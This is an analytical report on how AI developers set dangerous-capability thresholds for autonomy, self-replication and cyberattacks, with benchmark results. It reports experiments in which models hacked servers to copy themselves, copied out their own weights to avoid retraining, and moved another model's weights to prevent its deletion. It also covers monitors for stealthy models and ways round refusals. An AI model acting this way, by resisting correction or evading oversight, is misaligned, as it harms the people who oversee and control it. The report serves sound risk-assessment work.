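With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra failed only to find the equation behind a given curve, a problem that no agent solved. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a faulty answer key would likewise make a model look less capable than it is.

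The comparison also shows roughly how much the agents relied on web search. Without it, Astra's total fell to 46 and Opus's stayed the same, and no agent's total changed by more than five. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, because many of the problems rely on formulas that a person would have to look up. Cutting off a model's internet access may therefore reduce its scientific ability less than a developer would expect. The comparison doesn't show how much the agents depended on running code, since they could always do that. Search seemed to hurt GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, which solved 21 problems with it and 26 without. Much of the difference came from an early sign error that carried through a set of linked problems.

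Each agent had only one attempt per problem in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers could not rule out that answers had leaked. Even so, 98% is a very high score for problems this difficult.

The score still covers only part of a scientist's work. By the time a physicist has a calculation to do, someone has already chosen a worthwhile question and put it in a form that has a definite answer. In the researchers' experience, which they acknowledge they could not quantify, agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one of equal interest.

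### From set problems to whole projects

You et al. measured performance on the wider research process. They built 56 tasks, each representing at least two weeks of work, from research by 42 physicists. An agent receives the kind of instructions a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It then has 10 hours to review the literature, choose a method, produce results and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numerical results right and meet every essential requirement in a marking scheme that the physicist wrote and a separate AI agent applies.

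Five models took both tests. The physics problem scores in the table are for agents with web search, and the project scores are averages over three attempts at each task.

| Model | Set problems solved | Projects with correct numbers | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 11% | 4% |
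| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7% | 4% |

Opus's 27% was the highest of all 22 models tested. Factual knowledge explains little of the gap between the tests. Physicists read the records of runs that Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting and classified the 143 that the graders had failed, including nine that the graders had failed wrongly. They found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of these runs, poor physical intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27% and failure to follow instructions in 26%; some runs had several faults. Wrong calculations and missing knowledge were less common. The set problems tested reasoning and judgement only after an expert had framed the question. When the agent had to frame the question itself, reasoning and judgement became the main obstacle.

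Repeated attempts helped less than they would if failures were random. Opus passed 27% of individual runs, so three independent attempts would produce at least one pass on about 62% of tasks, but the actual figure was 45%. For Astra, the same calculation gives 55%, and the actual figure was 30%. As with METR's tasks, some projects contain an obstacle that a model runs into on every attempt. But Opus still completed many more projects with three attempts than with one, and an attacker who can tell which attempt worked may need only one success.

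The overall pass rate probably understates the capability that matters for severe harm. You et al. required work of publishable quality, with a well-argued paper, whereas someone building a weapon or breaking into a network needs only a result that works. The rate of correct numbers may be a better measure, and the best model got them right nearly half the time.

### Does general ability predict ability in a dangerous domain?

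Developers rely on a link between general and dangerous capabilities when they decide what to test. To decide whether a new model version needs a full assessment against Google's thresholds, the company looks at the version's general benchmark scores and at facts such as its size and origin. It may also run shortened tests for particular dangers. If general scores closely tracked dangerous capabilities, this approach would save much work at little risk.

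*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) suggests a close link between models' combined scores on many benchmarks and their METR time horizons. Across 14 recent reasoning models, the combined score accounted for about 98% of the variation in horizon. Donahue used this relationship to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. A month later, METR added an early version of the model, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the prediction was never cleanly tested.

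Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities will rise together across models released over a year or two. The high correlation is therefore of limited use to Google, which needs to know whether a particular new version has gained a dangerous ability when its general score has hardly moved. METR's tasks also overlap with the programming skills that general benchmarks test, so Donahue's result provides little evidence about other areas, such as biology.

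The link weakens as the work becomes less like a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used general scores to predict 80% horizons and compared the predictions with figures OpenAI and Google had published for the same models on internal research tasks. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap reflects a difference in measurement, because the companies' figures come from real work, some of which may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, an error of this size would make a general score useless for estimating how much of a real project a model could complete.

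METR has also found large differences between fields. Time horizons in other domains grew at similar exponential rates but from different starting points, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

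The two physics tests show that a ranking can easily change even within one science. Gemini 3.8 Flash came third of the five models on the set problems and solved 13 more than GLM-5.3. On whole projects, it passed none of its 168 runs, while GLM-5.3 passed seven. The set problems alone would probably have led a reader to pick the wrong model as the more capable researcher.

These comparisons cover software and science rather than attacks or weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous domains. They support running the domain tests when general ability rises by a large amount, but give much less support for skipping those tests when general scores stay flat. For example, further training on finding software flaws could make a model considerably better at cyberattacks while barely changing its results in physics or mathematics.

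## Autonomy thresholds

Autonomy was one of four domains in Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, and had a single threshold, autonomy level 1. A model would reach this level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The leading developers have since moved away from such thresholds, even as models have become much better at copying themselves.

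### Google DeepMind's autonomy level 1

Google was worried that an adaptable model could do harm in many ways, and that one able to pay for its own copies could do more harm without running short of resources. A fraudster, for example, normally has to hire people or rent computers to reach more victims, but a model at this level could fund and run extra copies itself. Google thought such activity would be especially hard to contain if well-equipped criminals supported it.

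Google classed autonomy as a misuse risk, so it was concerned about people deploying such a model. It mentioned misaligned AI only as a possible addition to later versions of its framework.

A model needs several abilities to reach the level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later divided them into four groups for a set of tests called RepliBench:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computers to run on
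- obtaining a copy of the model's own weights, which may mean stealing them from the developer
- installing the model on the new computers and getting it to work
- persisting, or keeping the copies running

A model would have to earn fairly little to rent its own hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested one capable model that runs on a single data-centre chip, which rents for about $1–2 an hour. A copy of that model would have to earn $24–48 a day to cover its rent, and more to pay for further copies. A larger model in the same experiments needed two faster chips, at $120–192 a day.

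Requiring a model to do all this autonomously fits poorly with the misuse classification. A criminal could open the accounts, pay the first month's rent, supply stolen weights and leave the rest to the model. A model that needed this help would fall below autonomy level 1, yet with a criminal using it, it could be nearly as dangerous as one that needed none.

### From replication to stealth

Google removed the autonomy domain in version 2.0, in February 2025. A footnote explained that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, Google's threat models suggested that the capability needed no extra deployment safeguards, and that the second level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND would protect the model weights well enough.

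The new section contained two levels for deceptive alignment, Google's term for AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Both concerned instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model would reach the lower level if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. As a safeguard, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. At the higher level, Google could not rule out the danger even with monitoring, and it had no safeguard ready.

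In April 2026, Google kept the lower level's definition almost word for word but made it a tracked capability level (TCL), the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its setting, and stealth means its ability to get around basic oversight. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the higher level, and its critical levels in the same domain are about machine-learning research.

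The new category brings weaker obligations. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only for models that reach a critical level. For a model at the tracked level, it periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, considering the model's tendencies, its abilities and the company's defences. If Google finds that the risk from internal use would be unacceptable without safeguards, it adds them, for example by monitoring the model's reasoning.

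Stealth and replication are also different abilities. A model could reach the stealth level but not autonomy level 1 by sabotaging its developer's work from inside the company's network without copying itself. Another model could reach autonomy level 1 with little stealth if it funded and ran its own copies while a criminal gang hid them from the authorities. The new level therefore fits the danger of a model working against its developer better than the danger Google described in 2024.

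*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the stealth level's definition "notably vague" and objects that Google does not say which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. The commentary considers stealth arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The phrase "cannot rule out" is part of the difficulty, because it makes the threshold depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests can rule out very little, so a strict reading would require it to treat even fairly weak models as having reached the level.

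Tests in this area generally examine whether a model can recognise its circumstances and avoid simple oversight in an artificial setting. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of situational awareness and related properties. They judged that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, mainly because the most rigorous study, by Phuong and colleagues in 2025, found that models lacked it. More generous scoring rules could have tipped that judgement the other way. The judgement also covers only models released by mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models that Google has to assess now.

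### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI began with a broader category, "model autonomy", which its 2023 framework tracked alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Early models were far from any dangerous level. OpenAI gave its 2024 model GPT-4o tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented cloud account. GPT-4o completed some steps but failed all 100 attempts at the full autonomous replication tasks.

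When OpenAI split this category in 2025 and kept thresholds only for self-improvement, it defined the two parts that became Research Categories as follows:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise one of OpenAI's High-level threats, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. This includes deceiving people when the plan calls for it.
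- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand the model's own operations, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm. It makes no difference whether someone told the model to do this. The definition excludes cases that also use abilities from a Tracked Category.

OpenAI uses Research Categories for abilities that need more threat modelling before it can measure them rigorously, and for those that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Long-range autonomy fits the second description. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong cyber skills might bypass the company's isolation and monitoring, which would compromise its ability to track every other risk. Its models got past such isolation the following year in the Hugging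 Face incident.

Neither category has a threshold that triggers safeguards. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category, however autonomous the model is. One argument OpenAI may offer in that report is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, but this has become hard to argue for models whose time horizons approach a working week. For autonomous replication, the only response OpenAI lists is to make it a Tracked Category, and OpenAI does not say what evidence would be enough to do so.

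Commentators disagreed about the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted the split but strongly disliked the demotion, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that RepliBench, published around the same time, showed that replication was close. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the research categories seemed good but expressed concern that a model might undermine safeguards in ways that were hard to notice.

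OpenAI has since addressed some of the same risks by other means. Its legal compliance framework of May 2026 covers "loss of control", which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as its Sol model. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to OpenAI, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These safeguards begin at a level of general ability, so OpenAI does not have to decide whether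 a model is autonomous before applying them.

### Anthropic and the European code

Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic removed its threshold for autonomous replication in stages. The original policy made this ability one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3, the company's stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, turned it into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. By version 3.0, in 2026, it was no longer among the thresholds for that level. The closest threshold in the current policy covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and a model could reach it without being able to copy itself.

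Developers that sign the European code of practice must assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. Uuk and colleagues treat autonomous replication as one of the properties that contribute to loss of control. A developer may therefore have to assess replication even if it has not defined a level at which it must act.

### Hard cases for the definitions

The definitions lead to different results in some fairly simple cases. The table applies three of the definitions literally. The last column uses the one in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, code and running environment, on other machines without human supervision.

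| Case | Google's autonomy level 1 | OpenAI's autonomous replication and adaptation | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can copy itself and pay its way, but does so only when told to | Counts | Counts, if it also resists shutdown and causes severe harm illegally | Counts, if nobody supervises the copying |
| A model spreads by breaking into computers and earns nothing | Does not count | Probably does not count | Counts |
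| An agent earns money but cannot obtain its own weights | Does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| A model earns its rent legally, copies itself and harms nobody | Counts | Does not count | Counts |

A model that copies itself only on request still has the capability. Air and colleagues summarise earlier experiments showing that a model's propensity to do so unprompted depends heavily on the situation. Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a group of servers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

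Models may also copy one another. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites experiments by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. None of the three definitions clearly covers this, because the model is copying another model rather than itself.

Ordinary computer worms have spread for decades without earning anything. Google's wording excludes a model that spreads this way, because it runs on stolen rather than rented hardware. OpenAI's definition probably excludes it too, because breaking into computers uses a cyber capability that OpenAI already tracks. That avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves replication by hacking to a cyber threshold that was not written with replication in mind. A worm can also spread through language models without copying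 them. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a malicious piece of text could copy itself between applications built on language models, while the models stayed under their owners' control.

An agent that has money but not its weights could buy more access to its own model from its developer, but the developer could then shut down every copy at once. It could instead rent a server and give its instructions to a downloadable model, though the result would be a different and perhaps weaker agent. If its own weights were already public, it could run its own model on that server. Two equally skilled models can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold only because one has public weights.

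In principle, a model without access to its weights could train a successor to imitate it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this and other forms of reproduction and found that small language models could replicate and evolve, improving through selection. Training a successor this way was still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. Securing the weights therefore remains a barrier to replication for the largest closed models.

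Google and OpenAI disagree most clearly about what the danger is in the case of a model that replicates itself but obeys the law. Under Google's definition, the ability to expand is dangerous in itself, because somebody could later turn it to harmful ends. OpenAI's definition requires crimes that add up to severe harm, so a law-abiding model could have thousands of copies running and still fall outside it.

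### RepliBench and the early tests

The UK institute published RepliBench in 2025, with 20 families of tasks across the four groups of abilities, and scored each family separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when allowed ten attempts at each task. The institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Those figures make the models seem closer to full replication than they were. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries has about a 7% chance of succeeding on a single try. An agent that had to get through four stages of that difficulty would finish about 6% of the time with ten tries at each stage, and about once in 50,000 runs with one try at each.

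In 2025, Pan and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested the copying process as a whole. They gave agents direct access to the destination computer, and a fairly small downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70% of attempts. This rate covers only copying, since the agents didn't have to obtain a computer or keep the copy running against opposition.

Uuk and colleagues judged the work by Pan and colleagues to be weak evidence that models could replicate autonomously, and RepliBench to be weak evidence that they could not. Because the two studies conflicted, their rules made the overall verdict "speculative", which describes the state of the evidence and does not mean that replication was unlikely. No agent in either study replicated and sustained itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. Uuk and colleagues published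 in October 2026 but stopped adding studies in August 2025, so their verdict leaves out the most informative experiments.

### Replication from end to end in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined the stages in one test. They told an agent on one computer to break into a second, which had a deliberately simple security weakness, then copy a model and its supporting software across and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The downloadable Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

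| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

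Leaving out refusals is reasonable for measuring capability, because an attacker can often reword a request or retrain a downloadable model to stop it refusing. But it makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of its runs, including those where it refused.

Better hacking explains almost none of the Claude models' improvement in replication. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time it did not refuse, but it usually failed at the last step, getting the installed model to respond. Opus 4.6 succeeded because it was much better at the ordinary technical work of moving and starting a large model. A cyber threshold based on breaking into systems could therefore miss most of the improvement in replication.

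The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a computer in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. In repeated trials, however, the larger Qwen model succeeded only 19% of the time at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At these rates, with one attempt at each stage, a chain of three would finish about once in a thousand tries.

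A real outbreak would not depend on one chain, since each copy could try many targets. As a simple model, suppose each copy attacks *n* suitable computers before someone shuts it down and succeeds on each with probability *p*. Then

*average number of new copies per copy = n × p*

and the population grows when the result is greater than one. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need at least 17 suitable targets, while at 33% it would need four. Time might not be much of a constraint. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

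Suitable targets are much scarcer. The target needed powerful graphics chips and enough storage for the model, and few computers reachable over the internet have such chips. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address, left out the usual defences and stored the necessary login details where an intruder could find them, which real organisations rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding computers that are both suitable and vulnerable, a step they did not test.

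A month later, *Signals in the Noise* still stated that agents could not replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It relied on the UK institute's work from 2025, so Palisade's results are stronger evidence on copying. The two positions are compatible if full replication includes finding targets and surviving attempts at removal. Neither shows whether a model has reached Google's autonomy level 1, because Palisade's agents never had to earn money or rent anything.

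These results weaken one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving replication without a threshold. Researchers can now measure most of the process from end to end, and scores differ clearly between model generations. Replication is also arguably irremediable, one of OpenAI's tests for a Tracked Category, because nobody could shut down a widely spread population of copies from a single place. The connection to severe harm is less developed. A few dozen copies on stolen servers would be an expensive nuisance, and none of these experiments shows how many copies it would take to cause severe harm, or what they would have to do. A lower threshold, like Google's tracked levels for significant harm, could require a closer assessment before that is known.

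## Cybersecurity thresholds

Most developers' cyber thresholds describe either an automated attack, in which the model breaks into a system by itself, or uplift, in which the model helps a person carry out an attack that previously required more skill or funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members' frameworks had converged on these two ideas, but not on how much help should count or how strong the target's defences should be.

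### Automated attacks and uplift

Automation mainly increases the number of attacks. A hypothetical gang of five people who can each attempt four break-ins a month makes 20 attempts a month. A model that carries out the whole attack might make thousands, even if none is more sophisticated than the gang's. Uplift mainly changes who can attack which targets. With enough help, someone who could previously only send crude phishing emails might get into a power company's control systems.

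The two cyber levels that Google set in 2024 match these ideas. Cyber autonomy level 1 covered automated, opportunistic attacks on poorly defended victims. Cyber enablement level 1 covered helping an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

A model could reach either level without the other. One that scans the internet for neglected servers and installs ransomware on them would reach the autonomy level, but it might not help anyone attack a power grid. Another that can't run any software might still reach the other level by explaining to an amateur, error by error, how to make a difficult attack work. If a model can carry out a sophisticated attack alone, an amateur only has to ask for one, so the most capable models would reach both levels.

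Automation is easier to test than uplift. Evaluators can run a model in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks, and see how far it gets. To measure uplift directly, they need a trial in which some people use the model and others use ordinary tools such as search engines. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and lists five abilities to check: planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a well-defended target without human help.

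The choice of attacker also affects what counts as uplift. Most of the frameworks the Forum compared focus on attackers with little skill and generally leave out state-backed groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. The Forum also considers it an open question how to count uplift across a population. Ten thousand novices who each become slightly more effective could overwhelm defenders even if none could carry out a severe attack.

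### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google has rewritten its cyber thresholds twice since 2024. The current sentence was already in version 3.0, and version 3.1 kept it.

| Version | Automated attack | Uplift | Baseline for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Not stated |
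| 2.0 (February 2025) | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | AI tools of 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No separate level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

In version 2.0, full automation was only one example of a way to cut the cost of attacks, so a model that left a person in charge could still reach the autonomy level if it made attacks cheap enough. The uplift level no longer referred to amateurs. Google now focused on "fairly well-resourced" attackers who could mount the same attacks for less money and therefore more often. Its examples of high-impact attacks included stealing sensitive information from a well-defended organisation and causing large, predictable effects on national infrastructure.

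Assessors could test for the tenfold reduction numerically. If an attack cost $1 million with the AI tools of 2024, a model reached the uplift level by cutting the cost to $100,000. Whether a model reached the level depended on the baseline, however. Suppose that an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $800,000 with the tools of 2024 and $90,000 with a new model. The new model cuts the cost about ninefold compared with the 2024 tools, which falls short of the threshold, but about elevenfold compared with no generative AI, which meets it.

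Replacing cost with expected harm removed some odd results. A model can now reach the threshold by making attacks more destructive, even if they are no cheaper, and no longer reaches it just by cutting the cost of attacks nobody wants to make. The new wording also covers every kind of attacker.

The version 3.1 threshold is much harder to apply because it no longer mentions an attacker, a target or a factor of ten, so assessors have to estimate expected harm, which is uncertain. Attacks on poorly defended organisations are the hardest to classify. Suppose a model automates break-ins at 50,000 small businesses and each loses $20,000, for a total of $1 billion. That model would easily have reached the 2024 autonomy level. Under version 3.1, Google's assessors must decide whether many small break-ins amount to "high impact" attacks and whether $1 billion is severe.

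Google could have filled this gap with a tracked capability level, as it has for weapons of mass destruction, but it has not created one for cyberattacks. It says it may add more of these levels as its threat modelling develops.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI puts more weight on automation. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. OpenAI gives two ways of doing this:

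- automating whole operations, from beginning to end, against "reasonably hardened targets"
- automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities"

Both routes to Critical require more of the model. It must be able to do one of the following:

- With tools, it finds zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and develops working exploits for them (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It does so at all severity levels, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
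- Given only a high-level goal, it devises a novel strategy for attacking a hardened target and carries out the whole attack.

The High threshold addresses the volume of familiar attacks, which OpenAI fears could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical threshold addresses attacks that nobody has prepared for. OpenAI gives military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure as examples of possible targets, and considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable.

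The required safeguards differ accordingly. For a model at High, OpenAI requires strong security controls, protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Google's cyber threshold does not trigger the last of these. For a model at Critical, OpenAI requires a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

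OpenAI introduces its two examples of High with "including", so other capabilities could qualify. For example, a model that negotiated ransoms with hundreds of victims at once would remove a different bottleneck and might also qualify. A model can reach Critical only by the two routes OpenAI lists.

OpenAI described High differently in a December 2025 blog post. According to Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025), the company warned that its coming models might develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or assist with complex intrusions into businesses and industrial sites. The framework does not require zero-days for High, so that part of the description is stricter, but assisting with an intrusion is a lower bar than automating one. The zero-day example also brings High close to the first route to Critical. The only remaining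 differences are the number and kind of systems the model can exploit, the range of severity and the amount of human help.

### Where OpenAI's wording is vague

**"Hardened" and "reasonably hardened."** A company might update its computers promptly and require two-factor authentication at every login, but forget about one old server. A model that gets in through that server has beaten a hardened target if "hardened" describes the company, but a weak one if it describes the part of the network that the model attacked.

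*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber range, or simulated network, with stronger controls than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help, but no security team was watching the network. Software settings alone might make a target "reasonably hardened", but a bank with round-the-clock monitoring is harder to attack than an identical network that nobody monitors.

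A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a popular remote-access product is clearly "operationally relevant", unlike a flaw in a program that nobody runs. The term is harder to apply to a flaw that works only after the attacker has stolen an employee's password. Such a flaw achieves nothing on its own, but many attackers could get the password by other means.

It is unclear how to count "many" systems in OpenAI's threshold. If a model writes exploits for 30 products that all contain the same faulty component, that could count as 30 systems or as one discovery. It is also unclear whether success on eight systems out of ten would be more or less impressive than success on 30 out of 1,000. OpenAI's description of the associated risk refers to exploits for "all software", which is far more than the threshold requires. OpenAI presumably uses "all severity levels" to mean that the model's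 discoveries must extend to the most severe flaws, although the phrase, read literally, would exclude a model that found only those and missed trivial ones.

If "novel" covers an attack that combines three well-known techniques in an unrecorded order, a great many ordinary attacks are novel. If it requires a completely new technique, very few attacks would qualify, and some very damaging ones would not. Novelty is also a poor guide to current harm. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. Such attacks fit High, which emphasizes volume, much better than Critical.

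Taken literally, "without human intervention" excludes a person restarting a crashed program, approving every command without changing any, supplying a stolen password halfway through, or telling the model to abandon a failing approach. Restarting a program adds nothing to the model's ability, but advice to change course supplies judgement the model lacked.

OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The paper describes the threshold in weaker terms than the framework, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed advice at one step in fifty would meet that description but might not meet the framework's threshold. The description also omits severity and does not require the systems to be critical. This summary for general readers does not necessarily change the rule, but an assessor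 who relied on it would classify a model as Critical sooner than one who used the framework.

### Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

The Forum also collected the thresholds of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and the table shows the main ones for cyber as of January 2026. Microsoft also has two lower levels, for models that only gather information or partly automate simple attacks.

| Threshold | Who attacks | What the model makes possible | Target |
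|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model | A complete break-in | A large company network with best-practice protection |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The model | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders fix them | Popular, well-secured software |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | Widespread economic damage through fraud and scams | People or companies |
| Amazon | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Not stated |
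| Microsoft, High | Someone with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Someone with low skill, or a well-resourced expert | Exploiting major flaws, or for the expert, novel and effective strategies | Hardened targets, for the expert |

Meta's numbers label different outcomes and do not rank them. Meta rates a model's contribution to each outcome separately as moderate, high or critical, so a model could contribute a great deal to fraud and very little to break-ins. Fraud need not involve hacking, so a developer that measured only technical skill could miss Cyber 3.

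Meta also gives the most concrete account of a strong target, citing full patching and multi-factor login as examples. Cyber 2 instead depends on whether a model can find and exploit a flaw before maintainers find and fix it. A model that needs two days succeeds if maintainers take a week, but not if they take a day. Faster maintainers could therefore move a model back below the threshold without any change to the model.

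Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises whenever a competitor releases something better. In the Forum's comparison, only Microsoft's threshold explicitly mentions well-resourced experts.

In January 2026, the Forum listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic too: the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples included chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no such threshold, so hacking skill alone, however great, triggers nothing under the policy. That skill could still add to the danger that Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI addresses, since a model with access to sensitive assets could do more harm if it could also break through security controls. Outsiders also have no published level they can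 use to check how Anthropic treats a model with strong cyber skills.

### Attack, defence and the moving baseline

The ability to find a flaw is equally useful to attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to fix it. A security team testing its own network may send a model the same request as a criminal. If developers remove the skill to make a model safe, they therefore also take it away from defenders. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they choose safeguards.

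Equal access doesn't guarantee an equal outcome, because defenders have more to do. An attacker needs one working exploit. The defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get it installed on every affected computer. The gap between the two can be written as

*days of exposure = days to install the fix − days to build the exploit*

counting from the day the flaw becomes public, with zero as the minimum. As an invented example, suppose attackers once needed 30 days to build an exploit and companies needed 20 days to install a fix. Companies that kept to schedule were never exposed. AI then cuts the attackers' time to one day and the companies' time to 10. Defenders are twice as fast as before, yet they are now exposed for nine days.

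Observers have disagreed about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that point software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later suggests that any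 advantage defenders had was beginning to shrink. But those attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, so they don't show that attackers were finding new ones faster than defenders.

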